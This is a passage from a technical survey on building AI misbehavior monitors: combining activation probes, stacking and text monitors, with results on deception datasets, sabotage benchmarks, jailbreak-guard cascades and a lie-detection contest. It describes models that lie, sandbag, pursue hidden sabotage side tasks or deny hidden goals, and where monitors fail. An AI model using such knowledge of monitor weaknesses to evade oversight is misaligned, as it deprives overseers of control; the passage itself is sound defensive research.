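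Feature probes also did worse when the test data differed from the training data. One feature identified the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. When the sentences were translated into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64 because the feature did not respond to the French phrase.

Weak baselines can hide such problems. When feature probes could use the highest value of each feature over the whole text, they beat ordinary last-token probes on 19.6% of tasks. That figure fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could use attention pooling.

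This design picks one probe per task, so it doesn't directly test whether adding a feature probe would improve a combined detector. A feature probe that is a little worse than an ordinary one could still improve an average of the two if its errors were different enough. For deception, Moustafa and colleagues found that probes on features and on raw activations of Gemma-2-27B performed about equally. However, most of those scores were close to chance, so the comparison is weak evidence about which input is better.

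Features did help in *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), from the interpretability company Goodfire. Goodfire and the Japanese technology group Rakuten wanted to find names, addresses, phone numbers and emails in English and Japanese messages to Rakuten's AI agents. To protect privacy, they trained probes only on synthetic messages. On real messages, feature probes had higher recall than probes on raw activations, including attention probes. Rakuten deployed the feature probes.

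Goodfire offers several possible reasons why its results differ from the earlier ones. The shift from synthetic to real data may have been larger, the task was to label individual tokens, and much of the text was Japanese. On English data alone, the features gave no advantage. The dictionary was also fairly small, with 32,768 features, which may have kept concepts from splitting into narrow variants such as "living room" in one language. A small text classifier fine-tuned for the task matched the feature probes on one measure of recall and beat them on another. The probes' success may not carry over to deception, because personal data is visible in the text itself.

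Interpretable directions can help a builder choose a probe's inputs even when they do not improve the probe directly. Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank features by relevance, based on their descriptions. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another. Yoo and Skapars had a language model read the texts that scored highest and lowest on each principal component and judge whether the contrast looked like deception in general or a quirk of the training set. A probe restricted to the best-rated components closed 78% of the gap to the best achievable selection on the trader's report, but only 25% on sandbagging.

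## Averaging, stacking or training one joint probe

A builder with several useful signals can average their scores, let a second small model learn the weights (stacking), or skip the separate scores and train one joint probe on all the activations. These options differ mainly in how much they must learn from labelled cases. For six layers with 4,096 activations each, averaging the layers' scores adds no weights to fit, stacking adds seven, and the simplest joint probe has 24,577. Extra weights can capture relationships between signals that an average ignores, but those relationships may not hold on new data.

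### The best weights for bell-curve scores

Suppose the scores follow bell curves, and their errors scatter and correlate in the same way among bad and harmless cases. Let μ be the list of the signals' separations and Σ the table of their error covariances. The best weights are then

w = Σ⁻¹μ

or any positive multiple of this, and the combined d′ is √(μ·Σ⁻¹μ). Statisticians call the resulting weighted sum Fisher's linear discriminant. *Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate* (2019) credits Su and Liu (1993) with showing that it has the highest recall of any weighted sum at every false-positive rate. Under these assumptions, no nonlinear rule can beat it either.

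The formula explains the earlier example of a late layer that detects lies and an early layer that reacts only to vocabulary. If their scores, A and B, each have a standard deviation of 1 and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, applying Σ⁻¹ to μ = (1, 0) gives weights in the ratio 1 to −0.8.

The difference A − 0.8·B still separates the class means by 1, because B has the same mean in both classes. The variance of this difference is 1 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36, so its standard deviation is 0.6. The d′ rises to 1/0.6 = 1.67, which gives the earlier AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.76 for A alone.

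Stacking can use B only if the builder includes it. Training a lie probe on the early layer alone would not produce B, because vocabulary does not separate lies from truths in that data and so gets no weight. A joint probe trained on both layers can learn the subtraction from the lie labels alone, which is the main theoretical advantage of joint training over combining finished scores.

### When the correlation changes

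These weights are fragile because they depend on the errors staying correlated. Below a correlation of 0.4, the subtraction does worse than A alone, and at zero correlation its AUROC falls to 0.71.

The same weights help under other shifts. Suppose the harmless texts in a new setting contain more of the vocabulary that causes the disturbance, which raises their B scores by 1 and their A scores by 0.8. The AUROC of A alone drops to 0.56, while that of the weighted difference stays at 0.88 because the two increases cancel. Learned weights can protect a detector when a disturbance becomes more common, but they fail when the link between the disturbance and the signal changes. A builder can check for this risk by measuring the correlation separately in each scenario of the labelled data. If it is near 0.8 in all of them, the subtraction is much safer than if 0.8 is the average of very different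 values.

Hollinsworth and colleagues subtract one probe score from another, which requires no fitted weights. They append a question to the transcript, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", and run the probe on two copies, one with the answer "No." and one with "Yes." The final score is the difference between the two probe scores. Both copies share the transcript, so errors caused by its topic or style should largely cancel, even on new data. If one score had a d′ of 1, the other a d′ of 0, and their errors correlated at 0.8, the plain difference would have a d′ of 1.58, close to the 1.67 from the best weights.

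### How much the plain average loses

Equal weights are best when the signals are equally strong and equally correlated. Otherwise, a weak signal can drag the average down. For two signals with separations d₁ and d₂, where d₁ is larger, averaging beats the stronger signal alone only if

d₂/d₁ > √(2(1 + ρ)) − 1

If two standardized signals have independent errors, their average beats the stronger signal alone only when the weaker one has at least 41% of the stronger one's separation. That threshold rises to 73% when the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to 95% at a correlation of 0.9, which is plausible for neighbouring layers.

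Fitted weights avoid this loss but often bring little further improvement. If two signals have separations of 1 and 0.6 and their errors correlate at 0.5, their average has a d′ of 0.92. The best weights give 1.007, barely more than the 1 from using the stronger signal alone. Large gains from weighting usually require negative weights, as in the vocabulary example, or signals with very different errors.

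Estimating the weights from a small sample also makes the detector less accurate. The ten signals in the earlier table, each with a d′ of 1 and error correlations of 0.3, reach an AUROC of 0.88 with equal weights, which are optimal for them. If the builder instead estimates the weights from 50 bad and 50 harmless cases, the AUROC drops to about 0.85, according to a standard approximation. With 20 cases of each kind it is about 0.81, and with 500 of each the loss almost disappears. Labelled examples of real misbehavior are scarce, so many builders will have few enough that the plain average is competitive.

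### Weights for a strict threshold

If the errors have a different spread in each class, there is generally no single set of weights that is best at every false-positive rate. For example, two independent signals, C and D, might each separate the class means by 2. C has a standard deviation of 0.5 among harmless cases and 1.5 among bad ones, while D has 1.5 among harmless cases and 0.5 among bad ones. Each signal has an AUROC of 0.90.

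Weighting C and D equally gives the highest AUROC, 0.96, but catches only 58% of bad cases at a 1% false-positive rate. Giving D only 0.22 times the weight of C lowers the AUROC to 0.93 but catches 76% at the same false-positive rate. The threshold for that rate depends on how widely the scores of harmless cases vary, and they vary much less on C than on D.

*Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate* lists several methods that fit weights to maximize recall at a chosen false-positive rate. A simpler option is to fit a few combinations with standard methods, then compare their recall and the plain average's at the false-positive rate the detector will use. This requires enough harmless validation cases to set the threshold, which are usually easy to collect.

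### Combining alarms instead of scores

Sometimes a builder gets only a yes-or-no alarm, for example from an outside filter. Chair and Varshney worked out in 1986 how to combine such alarms when their errors are independent within each class. If detector i has recall r_i and false-positive rate f_i, the rule adds

log(r_i/f_i) if the detector raises an alarm

log((1 − r_i)/(1 − f_i)) if it does not

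and compares the total with a threshold. As *Distributed Detection and Estimation in Wireless Sensor Networks* (2013) notes, more reliable detectors get larger weights.

For a detector with 9% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, an alarm adds 2.2 to the total and no alarm subtracts only 0.08. One alarm therefore outweighs 26 such detectors that raise none, which is why the majority vote in the earlier example caught almost nothing. If the detectors are identical, the rule reduces to raising an alarm when at least k of the K detectors do (Viswanathan and Varshney, 1997, *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors*).

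Each signal's threshold matters as much as the counting rule. The table compares three ways of combining eleven independent signals, each with a d′ of 1. All three have a false-positive rate of about 0.5%.

| Method | Recall |
|---|---|
| Two of eleven alarms, each with a strict threshold (1% false positives) | 27% |
| Eight of eleven alarms, each with a threshold halfway between the class means | 54% |
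| Average of the eleven scores, with one threshold | 77% |

A threshold that works well for one detector alone can work poorly when several are combined, and *Fusion of Correlated Decisions Using Regular Vine Copulas* (2018) makes the same point about sensors. *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (2026) emphasises that the Chair–Varshney rule is optimal only for the information that remains after each detector's output is reduced to a yes or no.

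The rule overstates the odds of misbehavior when the detectors' errors are correlated. Suppose two detectors each have 50% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. An alarm from one multiplies the odds of misbehavior by 10, so the rule multiplies them by 100 when both fire. If the second detector is a copy of the first, the correct factor is still 10.

*Optimal Data Fusion of Correlated Local Decisions in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* (1992) gives the exact correction, which requires the correlations within each class for every pair and every larger group of alarms. Ten alarms have 1,013 such coefficients per class, far too many to estimate from a few hundred examples of misbehavior. According to Viswanathan and Varshney, also choosing the alarms' thresholds optimally makes the problem generally intractable.

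Approximate models of the dependence can still help. In simulations, *Fusing Censored Dependent Data for Distributed Detection* (2015) found that rules modelling the dependence between sensors beat a rule that assumed independence. They performed almost as well when the true form of the dependence was not among their options. For correlated probes, a simpler precaution is to average their scores first and treat the result as one detector.

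In monitoring, harmless traffic is plentiful but real misbehavior is rare, so a builder may know each detector's false-positive rate but not its recall. *Decision Fusion with Unknown Sensor Detection Probability* (2013) studies this situation for sensors. One rule it considers is to count the alarms, which requires no estimate of recall. Counting is reasonable if the detectors have similar false-positive rates. Otherwise, an alarm from a detector that fires constantly counts as much as an alarm from one that rarely fires.

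### Stacking step by step

Wolpert introduced stacking in *Stacked Generalization* (1992). For a set of probes, the procedure is as follows.

1. Split the labelled texts into about five folds, keeping all texts from one scenario in the same fold.
2. Train every probe on four folds and score the remaining one. Repeat until every text has a score from probes that have never seen its scenario.
3. Divide each signal's scores by their standard deviation within a class.
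4. Fit a logistic regression to these out-of-fold scores, with a penalty on large weights and a ban on negative ones.
5. Retrain the probes on all the folds and apply the learned weights to their scores.
6. Compare the stack with the plain average and with the best single signal, on scenarios that played no part in the earlier steps.

Out-of-fold scores are essential because a probe can separate its training texts perfectly without learning anything useful. If the second model were trained on those scores, it would give the most weight to the probes that had memorised the most. The same problem can arise if versions of one text end up in different folds. Hollinsworth and colleagues guarded against such leaks when tuning their probes by keeping all rows built from the same source prompt on the same side of the training-validation split.

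Splitting by scenario is stricter because it tests whether the weights carry over to a situation that none of the probes trained on. Medical researchers have a similar choice when they combine biomarkers from several hospitals. *Developing Biomarker Combinations in Multicenter Studies via Direct Maximization and Penalization* (2019) cites earlier work in which resampling whole hospitals and resampling individual patients gave similar results. But many probes transfer badly between kinds of deception, so scenarios for AI misbehavior probably differ more than hospitals do. Splitting by scenario is therefore the safer default.

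Logistic regression is a natural second model because, if the log-odds of misbehavior are a weighted sum of the scores, its weights give the highest recall at every false-positive rate. A more flexible second model could capture interactions between signals, but it needs more labelled cases and can more easily overfit to particular scenarios.

Breiman recommended non-negative weights in *Stacked Regressions* (1996) after finding that they made stacking work better. In the vocabulary example, this constraint gives B a weight of zero, so the detector uses only A and has an AUROC of 0.76. With a negative weight on B, the AUROC would be 0.88 while the correlation holds but would fall to 0.71 if it vanished. A negative weight is worth allowing when there is a clear reason for it and it helps in every held-out scenario.

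In *Super Learner* (2007), van der Laan, Polley and Hubbard proved that stacking, which chooses a combination by cross-validation, does about as well as the best candidate once there is enough data, and the plain average can be one of the candidates. But the proof assumes that new cases come from the same population as the labelled ones, the assumption a misbehavior detector is most likely to violate. If the stack beats the average only slightly on the held-out scenarios, the average is the better choice.

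### Estimating weights without labels

Agreement between detectors can reveal their accuracy even if nobody knows the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed the classic method for cases where several doctors assess the same patients. Their algorithm estimates each patient's true condition, uses those estimates to calculate each doctor's error rates, uses the error rates to improve the estimates, and repeats until the estimates settle. It assumes that the doctors' errors are independent among patients with the same true condition.

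The same idea works for scores. If a share π of the cases is bad and the errors are independent within each class, the covariance of signals i and j over all cases is

covariance = π(1 − π)·d_i·d_j

Suppose half the cases are bad and three signals have separations of 2, 1 and 1. The first signal then has a covariance of 0.5 with each of the other two, and those two have a covariance of 0.25 with each other. Dividing 0.5 by 0.25 shows that the first signal is twice as strong as the second, without using any labels.

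This calculation fails when signals share errors. If the two weaker signals share an error that adds 0.5 to their covariance, the covariance rises to 0.75. The same division then gives 0.67, which makes the strongest signal look like the weakest. Jaffe and colleagues addressed this in *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (2016) by allowing for groups of classifiers with correlated errors and finding those groups from the pattern of covariances.

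Rare misbehavior is a harder obstacle for methods without labels. If one case in a thousand is bad, the difference between the classes contributes only about 0.002 to the covariance between two signals with separations of 2 and 1. A shared error that contributes 0.01 would be five times as large. Methods without labels are therefore more useful on a test set with many suspected bad cases than on raw traffic.

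### Choosing or averaging random seeds

Training the same probe design from different random starting weights, or seeds, produces more signals with little extra effort. Changing the seed hardly affects a linear probe, because logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has only one best solution. More complex probes can reach quite different solutions from different seeds.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, choosing the best of 100 seeds by validation error usually helped little, though the gain varied with the probe design. For the mean-pooled linear probe, the chosen seed's weighted test error was only 0.002 below the median. For a rolling attention probe with 20 heads and MultiMax pooling at test time, the error was 0.076 for the median seed, 0.045 for the chosen seed and 0.022 for the seed with the lowest test error.

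Selection therefore helped the unstable design greatly, but the chosen seed still had twice the error of the best one. For the linear probe with an exponential moving average, the chosen seed was slightly worse than the median (0.086 compared with 0.084). Validation data that differ from the test data, as they did here, do not reliably predict which seed will do best.

Averaging the scores of probes trained from ten seeds avoids having to choose one and removes most of the error that varies from seed to seed, though not the error from their shared training data or design. Running all ten still takes very little compute compared with a text monitor. Based on these results, averaging should help the unstable designs most, but this hasn't been tested.

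### The FIBS dataset

The most detailed comparison of averaged and joint probes comes from Hollinsworth and colleagues, who trained both on their dataset FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings). FIBS has 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, each with its own topic or format. The researchers labelled a transcript deceptive if the model's last reply contains a statement that the model believes to be false. The transcript itself usually shows this, for example when the reply contradicts an earlier tool result. The labels are therefore reusable, since they do not depend on which model reads the text.

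About three-quarters of the transcripts come from existing datasets, with an added follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" The original answer and the reply to the follow-up can each be honest or deceptive, in any combination, so the probe cannot succeed by always treating "Yes" as the lie. Another 18% contain replies that models gave in deception games, under instructions or pressure to lie, or after a conversation in which the assistant had behaved disreputably. The rest cover special cases, such as misreported tool results and very long conversations.

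The researchers included equal numbers of honest and deceptive transcripts and limited each family to 8,000. They estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong. The main weakness is a lack of realism. Most of the settings are artificial, only 5.5% of the transcripts contain written reasoning, and nearly all the text comes from models other than the one the probe reads.

### Two averages and two joint probes

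All four probe designs read the same six layers. The simplest design averages six linear probes, one per layer. The second averages six small neural networks instead, each with 256 hidden units. These two designs read only the last token of the answer to the follow-up question, while the two joint probes read every token in the final question and answer.

The covariance probe rescales each of a token's six activations, joins them end to end, and compresses the result into 64 numbers. It then computes how these numbers vary together across the tokens. An average can miss such patterns. If two of the numbers are (1, 1) at one token and (−1, −1) at the next, their averages are zero, just as they are for (1, −1) followed by (−1, 1). The covariance is positive in the first case and negative in the second.

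With C as the 64 × 64 covariance table, v as its average variance and I as the identity matrix, the main steps are

S = √(0.9·C + 0.1·v·I)

z_k = a_k·S b_k, for k = 1 to 256

score = w·z + u·m + c

The root is a matrix square root, and the second term under it stabilises the estimate when there are few tokens. The learned vectors a_k and b_k pick out useful patterns of joint variation. The vector m is an ordinary average of another 64-number summary over the tokens, and u contains the weights for m, so the probe can also use evidence in the mean. The order of the tokens does not affect the score.

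The axial probe is a small transformer that compresses each activation to 256 numbers and arranges the results in a grid with one row per token and one column per layer. Each of its four blocks first combines information across tokens within a layer, then across layers within a token. An additional learned column collects the evidence, and the probe reads its score from that column at the last token. For T tokens, alternating between the two directions takes about 6T² + 36T comparisons. For a long text, that is roughly a sixth of the 36T² needed to compare every cell of the grid with every other.

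### Results on sabotage

The researchers tested the probes on two benchmarks of hidden side tasks. They used 14 scenarios from SHADE-Arena, with 700 runs per agent, and 628 tasks from BashArena, with 3,140 runs per agent. Some runs in each benchmark are honest, meaning they contain no side task. Every step from the first side-task action onward counts as bad, and every other step counts as harmless. The researchers did not train the probes on these agents' runs.

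Among the larger models, the designs' AUROCs on SHADE-Arena differed clearly only on Kimi K3. There, the linear average scored 0.89, the network average 0.94 and the joint probes 0.98. The table shows the share of bad SHADE-Arena steps that each design caught at a 1% false-positive rate, with thresholds set on the test data. Its weight counts are for Kimi K3.

| Probe | Weights | Nemotron-3 Super | Nemotron-3 Ultra | Kimi K3 |
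|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of linear probes | 43,000 | 16.1% | 45.6% | 16.4% |
| Average of small networks | 11.0 million | 28.6% | 39.2% | 30.5% |
| Covariance | 5.5 million | 32.9% | 29.1% | 64.5% |
| Axial | 8.1 million | 38.6% | 29.9% | 61.2% |

The methods differ much more in recall than in AUROC, and their ranking changes with the model. On Kimi K3, the joint probes catch almost four times as many bad steps as the linear average, but on Nemotron-3 Ultra, the linear average is clearly best.

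The gap on Kimi K3 could also have a cause other than joint training, because the joint probes read more tokens than the averages did. Averaging six single-layer attention probes that read the same tokens as the joint probes would separate the effect of combining layers from the effect of combining tokens.

Tuning may also explain part of the gap. The researchers chose the training settings on Qwen3.5-397B and reused them for the other models. For the small networks on Kimi K3, other settings would have raised the mean validation AUROC of the individual layers from 0.917 to 0.946. The linear probes did best at the highest learning rate tried, and their loss was still falling, so they were probably undertrained. Kimi K3 also keeps its earlier reasoning in the transcript, but the researchers ruled this out as an explanation. When they kept the Nemotron models' reasoning too, the joint probes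 gained no advantage on those models.

The number of weights does not explain the result, because the network average has twice as many weights as the covariance probe. On another test, in which a hint leads a model to abandon the answer it believes, the joint probes consistently beat both averages. This supports the researchers' recommendation of a joint probe, though the result on Nemotron-3 Ultra is a good reason to keep the linear average as a baseline.

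The model's own answer to the follow-up question is another signal that takes little compute. The researchers compared the probability that the model would admit the deception with the probability that it would deny it. On eight models trained to pursue and deny a hidden goal, this comparison had a median AUROC of 0.913, versus 0.908 for the axial probe. It requires no probe training, so it is a good candidate for stacking with the probe if the two turn out to make different errors.

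### How much training data a joint probe needs

On the three largest models, training probes on 153,000 transcripts instead of about 39,000 improved all 12 combinations of model and design, and nine of the improvements were statistically clear. Most of the gains were below 0.01 in AUROC, but gains that small can matter near the top of the scale. Going from 0.980 to 0.987, for example, removes about a third of the wrongly ranked pairs. Two gains were much larger, both on Kimi K3. The axial probe gained 0.026 and the network average gained 0.175, which is another sign that the network's training was unstable.

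Variety mattered less than expected. On Qwen3.5-397B, the researchers held the number of transcripts fixed and varied the number of families. With 39,000 transcripts, using all 28 families instead of 14 changed the mean AUROC by at most 0.005, but with 6,000, several designs did clearly better with more than one family. This is consistent with the earlier evidence that varied data can make a failing probe work, because many FIBS families are already varied internally and share the same follow-up format.

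Most builders have far less data than this for a new kind of misbehavior. Too little data probably explains why the concatenated probe did poorly in the comparison by Lee and colleagues. With a few hundred labeled cases, averaging the scores of well-regularized probes is the safest choice. A few thousand cases from many scenarios are enough to try stacking. Joint probes become attractive with tens of thousands of cases, or when a general dataset such as FIBS covers the behavior.

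### Probes compared with text monitors

The text monitors in the study were language models that read the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results, but not its reasoning, and rated each step from 0 to 100. At a 1% false-positive rate, the covariance probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the bad steps on Qwen3.5-397B than Kimi K3 did as a monitor. But on Kimi K3's SHADE-Arena runs, the monitor GPT-6.1 Sol caught 65.1%, slightly more than the covariance probe's 64.5%.

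The table compares the covariance probe with Claude Haiku 5.5 on the same BashArena steps.

| Agent | Recall, probe | Recall, Haiku | AUROC, probe | AUROC, Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 73% | 35% | 0.980 | 0.976 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 66% | 51% | 0.972 | 0.967 |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 48% | 0.991 | 0.967 |

On Qwen3.5-397B, the probe catches twice as many bad steps even though the AUROCs are almost equal. The monitors' problem is partly how they assign scores. On BashArena, 4.6 to 11.9% of harmless steps tied for the top score, either because GPT-6.1 Sol gave them the maximum of 100 or because its provider blocked the request. As a result, no threshold could bring its false-positive rate down to 1%.

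The monitors also refused some requests, apparently because the transcripts resembled cyberattacks, and the researchers counted each refusal as the highest suspicion score. On Qwen3.5-397B's SHADE-Arena runs, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to assess about half of the bad steps and 5% of the harmless ones. Its refusals were therefore informative, but too frequent on harmless steps to allow a 1% false-positive rate. A combined detector can treat a refusal as a separate yes-or-no signal with its own weight, which keeps it from overriding a low probe score.

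## Adding a monitor that reads the text

A text monitor takes different input from a probe and is usually trained differently, so it is likely to make different errors. When a probe flags a harmless question because of one alarming word, the monitor may pass it because it takes the whole question into account. But the monitor can miss a lie about what the model knows, because the transcript may contain nothing that contradicts the lie.

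Combining detectors that make different errors helps most at strict thresholds. Suppose two detectors each have a d′ of 3 and catch 46% of bad cases at a 0.1% false-positive rate. If their errors correlate at 0.9, as those of two similar text classifiers might, averaging their scores raises recall only to about 50%. If the correlation is 0.5, averaging raises recall to 65%.

In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) found an early sign of this benefit in two much smaller models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They tested each model on three sets of questions, comparing the answer it rated most probable with the answer a linear probe favoured. They then took a weighted average of the two sets of probabilities, with the weight chosen on 500 validation examples. The average was more accurate than the probe alone in four of the six pairings of model and question set. The largest gain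 was on science questions, where GPT-J's own answers were right 84.1% of the time, the probe's 88.6% and the average's 90.5%. The other three gains were below one percentage point.

Averaging the probe's output with the model's own answer helped because each was often confidently right on questions where the other was unsure. Liu and colleagues found few cases where the two confidently disagreed, so the result applies more to factual errors than to deception. A model's own answer is also a poor substitute for an outside monitor if the model is trying to mislead.

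### Averaging or a cascade

The first way to join a probe and a text monitor is to average their raw scores:

combined score = α·probe score + (1 − α)·monitor score

This uses all the information in both scores, but the monitor has to read every conversation. The second way is a cascade, in which the probe screens everything and passes only suspicious cases to the monitor. The compute per conversation is then

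cost = cost of probe + share escalated × cost of monitor

If the probe escalates 5% of traffic, the monitor costs one-twentieth as much to run as it would on all traffic. Computer-vision researchers used the same idea in 2001 to discard most of an image with little computation before examining the rest closely, and McKenzie and colleagues combined probes with language models in this way to detect high-stakes conversations.

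A cascade's false-alarm rate depends heavily on whether its stages make the same errors. Suppose the first stage flags 1,000 of a million harmless conversations, and the second stage has an overall false-positive rate of 1%. If the stages' errors are independent, 10 false alarms remain after the second stage. If the second stage also flags half of the 1,000 conversations, 500 remain.

If scores follow a bell curve, an error correlation of about 0.7 among harmless cases leaves 500 false positives, and a correlation of 0.3 leaves about 85. A builder therefore has to measure the second stage's false-positive rate on the harmless cases that the first stage flags, because its rate on ordinary traffic can be far lower.

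When an alarm requires both stages to fire, the cascade catches more bad cases if the stages miss the same ones. Suppose the stages catch 95% and 90% of bad cases on their own. If their misses are independent, the cascade catches 85.5%. If the first stage misses only cases that the second would also miss, the cascade catches 90%. The second stage can't catch a case it never receives, so the first stage's threshold should be loose enough to pass nearly all bad cases to the second.

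### A probe and a classifier for Claude

Cunningham and colleagues tested both designs with their all-layer probe on Claude Sonnet 4. They compared the probe with two text classifiers, a small one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and an extra-small one about a third of that size. With every detector set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, the probe stopped more attacks than the extra-small classifier and almost as many as the small one. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

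Averaging the raw scores of the probe and the small classifier gave the lowest attack success rate, well below that of either alone. Averaging the two text classifiers helped only modestly, although that pair takes more compute. The researchers chose each pair's weight on the test set, which favours the combinations. The bias is probably small for the probe and small classifier, because equal weights were close to optimal and only one weight had to be tuned.

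The pairs also differed in rank correlation, which measures how similarly two detectors order the same cases. It was lower between the probe and the small classifier than between the two text classifiers, as the formula for averaging would predict. This was true even though the probe had learned from soft labels (probabilities) produced by another text classifier.

The researchers calculated these correlations on attempts to break the safeguards, so the results show more about shared misses than about shared false alarms on ordinary traffic, which matter more at a strict threshold. The probe might also have helped because it reads a different model from the one behind the classifiers. Averaging the small classifier with an equally accurate text classifier built on Claude Sonnet 4 would help separate the benefit of using activations from that of using a different model.

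In the production version, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe watches every exchange and escalates those above a threshold. A classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 then reads the exchange, and the system calculates

final score = 0.55·probe score + 0.45·classifier score

Keeping the probe's score in the final decision preserves most of the benefit of averaging. Suppose the system refuses at a final score of 4 and escalates to the classifier at a probe score of 1. An exchange that the probe scores just below 1 would need a classifier score above 7.7, a probability of more than 99.9%, to reach 4. The cascade therefore gives a different result from full averaging only when the classifier would give a very high score to an exchange that the probe scored low.

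The researchers ran the system on real traffic for a month starting 1 December 2025, without letting it act. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, or about one in 110 escalated exchanges.

The table compares this system with its predecessors. A high-risk vulnerability is a technique that obtains detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

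| System | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

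The production system uses about 40 times less compute than the single classifier that reads both prompt and reply. Part of the saving comes from more efficient models and software, including roughly a factor of three from the updated classifier. Comparing the system with the cascade of two text classifiers shows the probe's effect more clearly. In that cascade, the first stage uses a third as much compute as the second and escalates about 10% of traffic, so the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute needed to run the second classifier on all traffic. With a probe that uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5%, the total is about 0.055, eight times less.

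The evidence for better protection is weaker. At the rate found for the two-classifier cascade, 198,000 attempts would reveal 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, so finding only one could easily be chance. The refusal rate is also slightly higher than for the two previous systems, though the measurements come from different periods. The probe clearly reduced the computation needed without a visible loss of protection.

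### Two thresholds in the Gemini cascade

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes a cascade for requests about cyberattacks. Its language model returns only a yes-or-no verdict, so there is no second score to average with the probe's. The cascade therefore uses two thresholds on the probe's score. It treats prompts that score below the lower threshold as harmless and those that score above the upper one as attacks, and it sends the rest to the language model.

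The rolling-mean attention probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had different strengths, as these error rates show.

| Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary coding requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed attacks in short prompts | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
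| Missed attacks rewritten as stories | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Flash missed fewer attacks when the intent emerged over several turns or was hidden in a story. The probe did better on long prompts and on harmless questions that resembled attacks. These averages do not show whether the two fail on the same prompts. For example, they missed short attacks at the same rate, but they could have missed the same attacks or entirely different ones.

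On the study's weighted error, which penalises false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily, Flash scored 2.04% and the probe 2.64%. A cascade that sent about 8% of cases to Flash had a lower error than either. The researchers also report that a cascade can beat Flash at roughly one-fiftieth of its cost. If every prompt cost the same, sending 8% to Flash would cost about one-twelfth as much as sending everything. The one-fiftieth figure may therefore describe a cascade that sends fewer prompts to Flash, or the prompts sent may be shorter than average.

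The improvement in accuracy is uncertain. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, and the researchers swept the thresholds on test data, so the best point probably looks a little better than it would on new prompts. The saving in compute is much too large for these uncertainties to explain. Cascades with Flash did better than those with the larger, more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro at every cost. Sending more cases to the language model raised the error beyond a certain point, because the model began to replace the probe's correct decisions with wrong ones.

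The best thresholds depend on the language model's accuracy on the cases it will receive. Suppose a false alarm is ten times as costly as a miss, and the language model misses 10% of bad cases and flags 0.3% of harmless ones. If p is the probability of an attack according to the probe, the expected costs are

- p for letting the prompt through
- 10·(1 − p) for raising an alarm
- 0.1·p + 0.03·(1 − p) for asking the language model

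If we ignore compute, asking the language model has the lowest expected loss whenever p is between about 3% and 99%. But if the two detectors share many errors, the language model might miss 40% of attacks and flag 20% of harmless prompts on these uncertain cases. Asking it would then be the best choice only when p is between 77% and 95%.

Letting the probe raise an alarm alone saves compute, but if a harmless prompt contains enough alarming vocabulary to push the probe's score above the upper threshold, the probe flags it without Flash reading it. In Anthropic's cascade, by contrast, the classifier reads every exchange that might lead to a refusal. A builder who expects confident false alarms should therefore set the upper threshold very high or leave it out.

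### A contest between lie detectors

In July 2026, 19 teams submitted detectors to Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest*, a contest run with the National Deep Inference Fabric, which gives researchers remote access to models' activations. Nine other teams had prepared the datasets. The tested models came from the Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Nemotron 3 families and included versions fine-tuned to lie in various styles. A statement counted as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently said when it had no reason to lie.

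In the text track, a detector could read the transcript, question the suspect model and use a smaller trusted model, Qwen 3.5 9B, as a judge. In the other track, it could also access the suspect's activations and output probabilities.

EleutherAI led both tracks for most of the month with a detector based mainly on text. The judge first answers the user's question without seeing the suspect's reply. It then rewrites that reply as a numbered list of factual claims, leaving out persona, emphasis and hedging. Finally, it uses its own knowledge to decide whether the reply is honest or deceptive. The detector asks the judge this last question twice, with the order of the options swapped, to cancel any preference for either position.

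For the other track, EleutherAI added two internal signals. To compute the first, the detector shows the suspect model its own conversation as though someone else had written it, asks whether the final reply was accurate and honest, and compares the probabilities of "no" and "yes". On every transcript, this signal has the same weight as the judge's score. The second is a linear probe, which the detector uses only if the transcript contains tool calls and the judge finds no factual claims to check. The team restricted the probe's use because its probes had ranked lies below honest answers on some new datasets.

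The table shows the mean AUROC over the three model families on the contest's two validation sets, Iris and Notus.

| Detector | Iris | Notus | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' best baseline probe | 0.746 | 0.543 | 0.644 |
| Organisers' text judge | 0.961 | 0.556 | 0.758 |
| EleutherAI, text only | 0.966 | 0.885 | 0.926 |
| EleutherAI, with internal signals | 0.987 | 0.903 | 0.945 |

On Notus, questioning the judge more elaborately raised AUROC by 0.33, while adding the internal signals raised it by only 0.02. For Nemotron on that set, the internal signals lowered AUROC from 0.923 to 0.905. On the final day, the team SAIN overtook EleutherAI with about 0.95 on text alone and 0.97 in the other track, again a gap of about 0.02. SAIN's method used a fine-tuned model, extensive prompting and a single pass through the text.

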